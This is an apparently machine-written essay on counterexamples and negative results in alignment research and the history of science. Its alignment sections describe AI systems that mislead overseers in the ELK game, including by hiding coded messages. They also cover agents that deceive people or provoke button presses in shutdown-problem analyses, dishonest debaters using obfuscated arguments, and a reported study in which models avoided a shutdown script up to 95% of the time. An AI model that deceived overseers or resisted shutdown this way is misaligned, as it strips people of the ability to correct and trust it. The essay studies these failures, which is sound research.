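Alignment researchers sometimes publish counterexamples, which are cases where a proposed scheme would fail. A counterexample is narrower than an impossibility proof because it applies to only one scheme or family of schemes. But unlike a report that a team gave up, it gives readers an argument they can check. The clearest success is in AI debate, where a failure that two researchers described in 2020 has shaped the design of new methods since.

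### Builders and breakers

Christiano and colleagues turned the practice into a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system to report what it knows. A breaker describes a possible situation in which the training would produce a system that misleads people. The builder then has to argue that the situation makes no sense, argue that the training would work there, or make a new proposal. The breaker only has to show that the situation could happen, even if it is unlikely, and that the system would give a clearly wrong answer it knows is wrong.

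Their main test case builds on the story of the diamond in the vault. The system and its human overseers both reason with networks of linked variables, but the variables differ. For example, people think about where the diamond is, while the system may track what occupies each point in space. A direct translator converts the system's variables into human ones. A human simulator uses only the planned actions and the predicted footage.

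One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A watcher who checks only a few others sees nothing wrong, so a system that imitates the watcher gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds with a better human simulator that checks all hundred flaws. It does as well in training as an honest system, but it still misses tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

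Another proposal is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map the system's concepts to human ones. But that mapping grows as the system's concepts move further from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the system thinks in terms of atoms or fields, working out how many people are in a room could take more code than simulating a person.

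A third proposal is to reward answers that depend only on the early steps of the system's computation, since the system has to work out that a robber took the diamond before it can predict what the camera will show afterwards. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, although the robber may not have decided whether to take it. A system that reports what people will believe can therefore answer from earlier steps than an honest one.

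These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising computation time, since simulating a person's reasoning is slow. Their counterexample to this penalty works only if the training questions are easy enough to answer by simulation, and they thought a clever choice of questions might get around it. They concluded that training probably has to use information about the system's internals as well as its answers, which fits the theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026.

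### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the report, invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample listed so far, so that a breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The centre's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent 30 proposals in the first round and eight of them won a total of $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the centre ultimately received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all.

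The most common winning idea was to reward a system for giving answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the first system's internal state. A human simulator would have little to tell the second AI, while an honest system could tell it what had happened. The first counterexample is a system that hides a coded message in its choice of words. Some entrants prevented this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker then imagined a system that hides the message in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

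The centre gave only an honourable mention to proposals that the first trick defeated, because it expected that trick to be available almost always. It gave prizes to proposals that only the second trick could defeat, because that trick requires an additional pessimistic assumption about the world. The prize-winning proposals had therefore made the breaker's job harder without solving the problem.

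Most submissions explored approaches the centre had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. The entrants may have converged partly because they all worked from the same report, with its test case and list of strategies.

The Alignment Research Center then turned to the more basic mathematical question of how to formalise the "presumption of independence", roughly the habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. It described this work as central to its approach to latent knowledge. EleutherAI, another research group, began using real models to study the problem that Christiano and colleagues had posed. None of the proposed solutions, including those from the contest, had survived the game, but the problem had given other researchers something definite to work on.

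### The shutdown button

An older series of counterexamples concerns whether an AI system would let people turn it off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happened, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

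Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simpler version with a shutdown button. An agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, a number that represents how well an outcome meets its goals. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
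2. not try to prevent the press;
3. not try to cause the press;
4. build other agents only if they also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They rejected the obvious idea of adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that still wants to avoid shutdown would look for ways the penalties didn't cover. They compared the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to compete with the heating coil.

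Another simple idea is to give the agent a fixed reward *c* for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose its normal work is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by deceiving people, but this reduces the value of its work to 9. Its expected reward is 5 + 0.5*c* without deception and 8.1 + 0.1*c* with it, so the agent does better by deceiving people whenever *c* is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the chance of a press to 90% with the same reduction in the value of its work, it does better by doing so whenever *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved in general that a reward that is too low gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that is too high gives it a reason to provoke shutdown, perhaps by doing something alarming.

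Utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let *U_N* be the utility from the normal goal and *U_S* the utility from shutting down. The agent maximises

*U* = *U_N* if nobody presses the button, and *U_S* + *θ* if someone does,

where *θ* = E[*U_N* | no press] − E[*U_S* | press].

E stands for the expected value, given the agent's first action. When someone presses the button, the two shutdown terms cancel on average, so the agent expects E[*U_N* | no press] whether or not anyone presses it. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

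But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into the agents it creates, so it fails the fourth requirement. It can also fail the third, because it can gain by making sure that people shut it down whenever its plan fails. Suppose the plan is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 10, or fail, which is worth 0. If button presses are unrelated to the outcome, the agent expects 5. If it arranges for someone to press the button after every failure, every case without a press is a success, so it expects 10.

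Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open". The LessWrong forum's reference page on *utility indifference* describes a variant in which *θ* compares the best that the agent could achieve in each case. According to the page, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, found a flaw in this variant too. The page adds that the minus sign in *θ* should have been a warning, since an agent has an incentive to lower any utility that its goal subtracts.

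Later researchers have used the list of requirements and the recorded failures. In 2024 Thornley reduced the problem from the 2015 paper to three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one. This suggests looking for agents that have neither preference. Thornley later proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, so that they would have nothing to gain by running longer.

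Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it learned how to escape human control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had already recorded the main objection, that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein credits them and argues that the danger is less serious than it looks. Their objection did not prevent a new proposal, but it gave Goldstein a specific problem to address.

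### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. One AI breaks its answer into smaller claims, another attacks the weakest, and they continue until they disagree about something a person can check. The original 2018 theory assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe testing this with people, who debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word early on and chose its meaning later. For AI debaters, the fix was to save a copy of the debater when it used the word, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. But the researchers had no fix for what they called obfuscated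 arguments.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which.

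Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but it isn't clear which. The debater then splits each assertion in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

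A judge could refuse to accept any argument of this kind, but many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound and the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example itself to cause trouble, because an honest debater might convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than checking the test for primes. They were more worried by the physics arguments, which had no such obvious sign of trickery. They wrote that a judge could still trust arguments that were short enough to check, or robust enough that they would be wrong only if they contained many flaws.

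### How the record shaped later debate protocols

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) set out to overcome this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, citing Barnes's 2020 account of it. They explain that a 2024 protocol had avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument, but this gave up the main advantage of debate, which is that a judge needs to look at only a small part.

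In their protocol, a prover splits the main claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one a person can judge. The prover earns a reward only for getting the direction right, and earns more the further off the estimate was.

The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among ten and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick, the estimate is off by about 0.01 in the next round, so a dishonest prover gains almost nothing this way.

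The guarantee that honest provers can win assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller question that comes up. It also assumes stability, which means that small errors in the smaller answers don't have a large effect on the main answer. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the main answer changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number.

For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has a *ρ* of 100. This is a mathematical version of the robustness that Barnes and Christiano described.

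If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. That is the safer mistake, but the protocol still does not work for the long physics arguments in which every step matters. It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so that number has to stay small.

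An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, then helped write the next paper in the series. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the second debater win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the argument passes that test, the second debater picks one of its smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues from that claim.

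If there are three rounds and each has a *ρ* of at most 4, this protocol catches a false answer in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. Running 300 debates on the same question would therefore catch it with about 99% probability. By comparison, if each split produces 99 smaller claims, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. The guarantee also applies to each individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed only that dishonest provers would lose on average.

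Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same class of problems if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Going further would require some other information about how people judge. Within six years, the record of a trick in a physics debate had led to a theorem about what debate can achieve. The theorem doesn't cover every risk. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters could follow the rules honestly and still use the transcript to disclose information that they shouldn't.

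### Do worst-case counterexamples rule out too much?

A method that rejects a scheme at its first possible failure will reject some schemes that would have worked. Christiano and colleagues accept that real systems would reason in messier ways than their test case assumes. A penalty on computation time might produce an honest system in most realistic cases, which would be very useful to a developer with no better option.

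Thorstad (2026) makes a related criticism in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An argument that shutdown resistance could lead to catastrophe has to show that agents would resist even when their actions were about to cause one. That requires further assumptions about their goals, because a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. Thorstad also argues that the proposed solutions reduce systems' performance, so it matters whether the problem is real enough to justify that loss.

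Evidence from real models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models, and the three most capable avoided a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In another study, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the avoidance. None of these tests involved a situation in which resisting shutdown would have caused serious harm.

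Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on today's systems may fail soon after systems learn to outsmart people, with little warning and little time to find another. Researchers can do worst-case reasoning without access to those future systems. They can also test many schemes on paper in the time it would take to build one, and experimenters can learn from a counterexample what to look for even if nobody finds a complete solution.

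This is a good reason to look for counterexamples, but it doesn't settle how much weight each one deserves. A builder usually can't run an experiment to show that the breaker's situation is unrealistic, so the outcome depends on judgement. The Alignment Research Center admitted to making fuzzy decisions and applying slightly inconsistent standards during the contest. The case against debate was stronger because people had produced obfuscated arguments in real debates.

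As with impossibility results, readers can remember that a scheme failed but forget under what conditions. Someone who learned only that obfuscated arguments defeat debate might have dropped the whole approach in 2020, although the original post described the kind of argument that could still work. The contest's grading partly avoided this problem by distinguishing proposals that failed under the existing assumptions from those that failed only after the breaker added a new one.

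## When does a negative result close a research direction too early?

A research direction closes when the people who could work on it or fund it stop considering it. A negative result is a good reason to close a direction if it covers the versions of the idea that people would otherwise have tried. If it doesn't, the closure may be premature. The history of science has two famous examples of premature closure, although historians dispute both, and alignment research has a possible one that is still unfolding.

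### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. The simplest kind multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out mathematically what such machines can't do.

The best-known example is exclusive-or (XOR), which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be *w₁* and *w₂* and the threshold *t*. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must be 1 when either input is on alone, so *w₁* and *w₂* are each greater than *t*. But then *w₁* + *w₂* is greater than *t* as well, and the machine wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

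One intermediate unit solves the problem if it switches on only when both inputs are on and then subtracts 2 from the total. With both input weights at 1, the total is 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

The book's main theorems cover larger machines, in which many fixed units each take input from part of a grid of points and one trained unit combines their outputs. Such a machine can determine whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one fixed unit takes input from the whole grid. To determine whether a shape on a 100 by 100 grid is all in one piece, the machine needs some units that take input from many hundreds of points. The design was meant to combine small local observations, so these requirements defeat its purpose.

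For networks with several trained layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Papert later complained that AI researchers had treated their book as proof that neural networks were bad in general. *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, repeats the common story that the critique triggered the first "AI winter", a long gap in research and funding.

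The history in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) doesn't fit this story well. Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephones, and the group at the research institute SRI stopped when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't get money for a large project. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, recalled that this was already the case "well before" the book.

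Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and defence agencies increasingly wanted applications. ARPA, the defence agency that gave the largest grants, had chosen symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols by rules. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970, arguing that the simple perceptron was only a first step. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

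Minsky and Papert may still bear some responsibility despite the dates, because many of their arguments were already well known by the mid-1960s. Olazaran describes their book as a last push. He belongs to a school of sociology that attributes the end of scientific disputes to allies and resources rather than better evidence, so he was likely to emphasise funding. But researchers also faced a technical problem, because they knew that extra layers would help but had no good way to train them.

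It is hard to say how much the closure held the field back. Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and others kept working through the 1970s, so Minsky overstated the gap when he said that ten years passed without another significant paper. Methods for training several layers helped to revive the field in the 1980s. More funding might have produced those methods sooner, but Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's early work, thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

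### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the odds of each measurement result. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about a particle that determine the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out all such theories.

The proof relies on a rule about averages. For any two quantities *R* and *S*,

Exp(*R* + *S*) = Exp(*R*) + Exp(*S*),

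where Exp is the average over many systems prepared in the same way. Von Neumann applied the rule even when no experiment can measure *R* and *S* together. Ordinary quantum states obey it. But he also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state a quantity has only one possible value, which is also its average, so the values themselves would have to add up.

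*Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) uses a particle's spin to show that the values of two quantities can't always add up to the value of their sum. In suitable units, spin measured along either of two perpendicular directions is +1 or −1, so the two values can add up only to −2, 0 or 2. But measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics assigns to their sum gives +√2 or −√2.

The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had no grounds for assuming the rule for these hypothetical states. The physicist John Bell made the same objection independently in 1966. A hidden-variable theory has to reproduce the quantum averages, but it can do so even if the rule fails in every individual hidden state. David Bohm had already published a hidden-variable theory in 1952 that matched the predictions of quantum mechanics.

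The proof had nevertheless been widely accepted, which *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes to von Neumann's high reputation. Even Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a theory like Bohm's in the 1920s, later admitted that he had overestimated the theorem's scope.

Some philosophers think von Neumann's readers made the mistake. Bub argues that the rule defines what a "sum" means when no experiment can measure both quantities. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees, and points out that von Neumann claimed only that hidden variables can't fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of his assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a real restriction that he failed to question. *Hidden Variables* (2024) has since defended von Neumann's analysis. Neither side thinks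 the theorem rules out Bohm's theory, but they disagree about whether von Neumann or his readers lost track of the theorem's limits.

Dieks doubts the usual account, in which this set physics back three decades. Hermann sent an early version of her criticism to leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying for Niels Bohr, conceded at once that mathematics alone couldn't exclude hidden variables, but he and his colleagues rejected them on physical grounds. Hermann also came to think the search for them was unnecessary, and the summary she published for scientists didn't mention von Neumann.

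Bell asked whether every hidden-variable theory must, like Bohm's, let distant events affect one another, and his theorem showed that it must. More physicists might have considered the question earlier if they had taken such theories seriously.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for interpreting a language model. It learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few units, called latents, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hoped each latent would correspond to a concept people could recognise.

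In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to a small model, Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful SAE latents to work better on the new examples than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activations.

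The opposite happened. The probe scored 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Detectors that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

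Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. It scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 below it on new ones, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. SAEs did help the researchers find and fix one flaw in the training data. A latent that responded to question marks led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions.

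The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They didn't call SAEs useless, and said they might return to this research if someone made progress on the core problems. They also admitted it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. For example, "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAEs might have learned those concepts badly.

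Interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so the result showed less about SAEs than the team thought. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that the team had also based its decision on other failed applications and on known defects in SAEs, such as missing concepts.

Other studies have mostly supported the team's doubts about SAEs as detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

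But SAEs may be better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, as Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position* (2026). This would explain why a search for harmful intent went badly while the question-mark latent was useful. SAE research has continued since DeepMind's decision, though it is unclear whether there is less of it.

### How conditions get lost

When people pass on a negative result, they tend to drop its conditions, because "neural networks don't work" is easier to remember than a theorem about units that each see part of a grid. If the result's author is famous, fewer people check the original. Funders and students then move elsewhere, and soon hardly anyone is left who would notice that an untested version of the idea had become practical. Like Zollman's doctors who stop prescribing a drug, researchers no longer produce the evidence that could change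 their minds.

None of the three cases fits this account completely. Much of the funding for perceptrons had been withdrawn before the book appeared, so the book may have done more to keep funders from returning than to make them leave. Von Neumann's case shows the role of prestige, but Dieks gives good reason to think that physicists would have neglected hidden variables anyway. DeepMind's report stated its limits clearly, and only one team changed its plans because of it, but a summary such as "DeepMind gave up on SAEs" would omit those limits.

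### Most closures are probably right

The well-known cases of research directions closed by mistake are a biased sample, because historians have little reason to write about ideas that failed and were never revived. Denicoff, speaking as a funder, told Olazaran that a programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years, and that later advances are slow and expensive. He had often heard researchers claim that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough.

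A field doesn't have enough researchers to keep every direction open. Suppose it has closed 100 directions and was wrong about five of them. Keeping two people on each would take 200 researchers. If instead one researcher could retest a direction in a month, and a retest caught half of the mistakes, checking all 100 would take 100 months of work and recover 2.5 directions on average. That is 40 months of work for each direction recovered, which could be well worth it if one of them mattered. AI agents might greatly reduce the time researchers spend on these checks.

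### Telling the two apart

The best evidence that a negative result is closing a research direction too early is that it doesn't cover what supporters want to try next. *Perceptrons* didn't cover networks with several trained layers, and von Neumann's theorem didn't cover theories like Bohm's. A close reader of the originals could have found either gap at the time.

When no proof settles the question, it matters how many independent groups have made a serious attempt. The two SAE studies from 2025 are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, but their comparisons with strong simple methods are still valuable. The same researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that future SAEs might prove useful even if current ones are not. It also matters why a group stopped, since the end of a grant is little evidence about whether the idea was sound.

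A fair test must also be one that supporters accept before they see the result. For SAEs, experimenters could hide an unexpected behaviour in a model and give two groups of auditors the same amount of time to find it, one using SAEs and the other using the best simpler tools. If the SAE groups kept losing across different models and teams, the field would be justified in stopping work on SAEs, even for discovery. If they kept winning, the field would have good reason to reinvest. The simpler tools could be hard to beat, since Marks reports that searching the model's training data by meaning did well in one such exercise.

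## What brings neglected scientific ideas back?

Neglected ideas sometimes return, as neural networks did in the 1980s. Researchers who study citations use the term "delayed recognition" for papers that attract little notice for years and then a great deal. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, called such papers "sleeping beauties" and found that, of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 drew at most one citation a year on average for ten years and then more than 20 in total over the next four.

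### How common is delayed recognition?

Counts like this depend on where the researcher sets the cut-offs. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided cut-offs by giving every paper a "beauty coefficient":

*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*).

The sum runs from the year of publication to the year the paper's citations peak. Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, and *ℓₜ* is the height in that year of a straight line drawn from the first year's citations to the peak. The coefficient is large when citations stay far below the line for a long time and then rise sharply.

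Suppose a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The line passes through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the gaps are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0. The divisor is 1 wherever the gap is above zero, so *B* is the sum of the gaps, 15. A paper with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations follows its line exactly and has a *B* of 0. If the first paper had gone ten years without a citation before getting its 10, *B* would be 45.

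Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science. They found no gap in the values between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. It is still uncommon, though. A *B* of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, so the paper that waited ten years for 10 citations would be in that group. The sample left out nearly 13 million papers that had no citations.

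Most neglected papers stay neglected. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found that of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. With different cut-offs, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of a revival at about one in a thousand. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed papers will remain so "simply because they are not interesting".

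When a neglected idea does revive, the people who find a use for it often work outside the field that ignored it. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field.

### Premature discoveries

A discovery may go unused because few people know about it, or because those who do can't do anything with it. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent wrote about the second case in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if its implications can't be connected to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps.

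Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists discussed the result but did little with it for eight years. At a 1950 symposium on the first half-century of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing mention, and that essayist doubted Avery's material was pure DNA. Many scientists still thought DNA consisted of the same four units repeated in a fixed order, which would mean it could carry no more information than starch.

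Two findings supplied the missing steps. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between organisms. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters while most of its protein stays outside. Geneticists changed their minds within months.

Stent explained in the same way why Gregor Mendel's work was neglected. Mendel reported his experiments on peas in 1865, and biologists took 35 years to build on them. In 1865 they knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to discrete units of heredity, and they weren't used to statistical arguments. By 1900 they had watched chromosomes divide, and statistics had become common in biology.

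Historians have questioned this story. Robert Olby and Augustine Brannigan argued that Mendel was mainly studying plant hybrids, and that readers at the time took the paper as a contribution to that subject. Wilhelm Focke's 1881 survey of plant hybrids cited it. On this account, the paper was known and could be understood, and its importance changed when botanists around 1900 began to ask a different question.

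The two accounts differ on whether better search would have helped. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* notes that Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, asked in 1970 whether scientists would still have ignored Mendel if they'd had a citation index. If Stent is right, they probably would have ignored him anyway, just as geneticists who knew Avery's work failed to use it. If Olby and Brannigan are right, an index would have helped only someone already asking about heredity.

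Stent's account fits Avery better than Mendel, but it doesn't help identify which neglected ideas are true. One of his own examples of a premature claim was that an injection of tissue extract could give one animal another's memories. Few neurophysiologists checked the claim, and the experiments behind it proved hard to repeat. According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solids was ridiculed and then neglected for decades, but he too thought this "could not have been avoided". He believed that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view.

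### What makes a revival possible

A new need can revive a paper that faced no particular conceptual obstacle. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club that split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until physicists writing programs to find communities in networks needed a real network to test them on. Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's, and it became a standard test. Practical needs outside academia can also revive papers. Van Raan found that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics revived when a patent mentioned them, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

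Personal contact can matter too. A 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans got no citations for ten years, the most extreme case in van Raan's first study. In 1995 the physicist Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon it described. A colleague then remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Polchinski cited it, and it received 64 citations in four years.

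These cases suggest four conditions that help a revival, some of which people can arrange in advance:

| Condition | Example | Can people arrange it? |
|---|---|---|
| The work is written down and findable | Focke's survey cited Mendel | Yes |
| Someone has a use for it | Network researchers needed test data | Partly, by describing possible uses |
| A missing technique or result arrives | Chargaff, Hershey and Chase made sense of Avery's result | Rarely, but a record can state what is missing |
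| A respected researcher cites it | Polchinski cited Romans | Partly, by telling such people about it |

The list comes only from ideas that did return, so it can't show how often an idea meets all four conditions and stays forgotten. But the first condition is the easiest to meet, and without it the others can't revive the original work; at best, someone will have the idea again.

### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

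AI could shorten the neglect of an idea by finding old work as soon as someone has a use for it. The best evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered problems through more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes how the search began. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about problem 339, which he thought looked too easy to be open, and it found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

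Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found papers that already solved them. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet.

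Finding existing solutions to these Erdős problems was harder than it may sound. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains why people had missed them. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general result in different terms, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the published review of that paper leaves it out. Most of the supporting argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

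Google DeepMind tried this on a larger scale in December 2025, running an agent on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues report that 13 of its answers were correct and addressed what Erdős had meant. Five appeared to be new. The agent found another five in the literature and worked out the remaining three itself, but those three turned out to have published solutions already. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) later gave the split as four new and nine old. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

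The team spent longer checking whether solutions were new than on any other step, and this check cut their count of new solutions from nine to five. Others have also mistaken old results for new ones. Quanta Magazine recounts that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof for problem 333 as the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in 1977.

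According to Howlett, AI had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved by February 2026, mostly through literature search. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted about 80 AI-assisted literature searches in the community's records through June, and about 60 new solutions that AI had found largely on its own.

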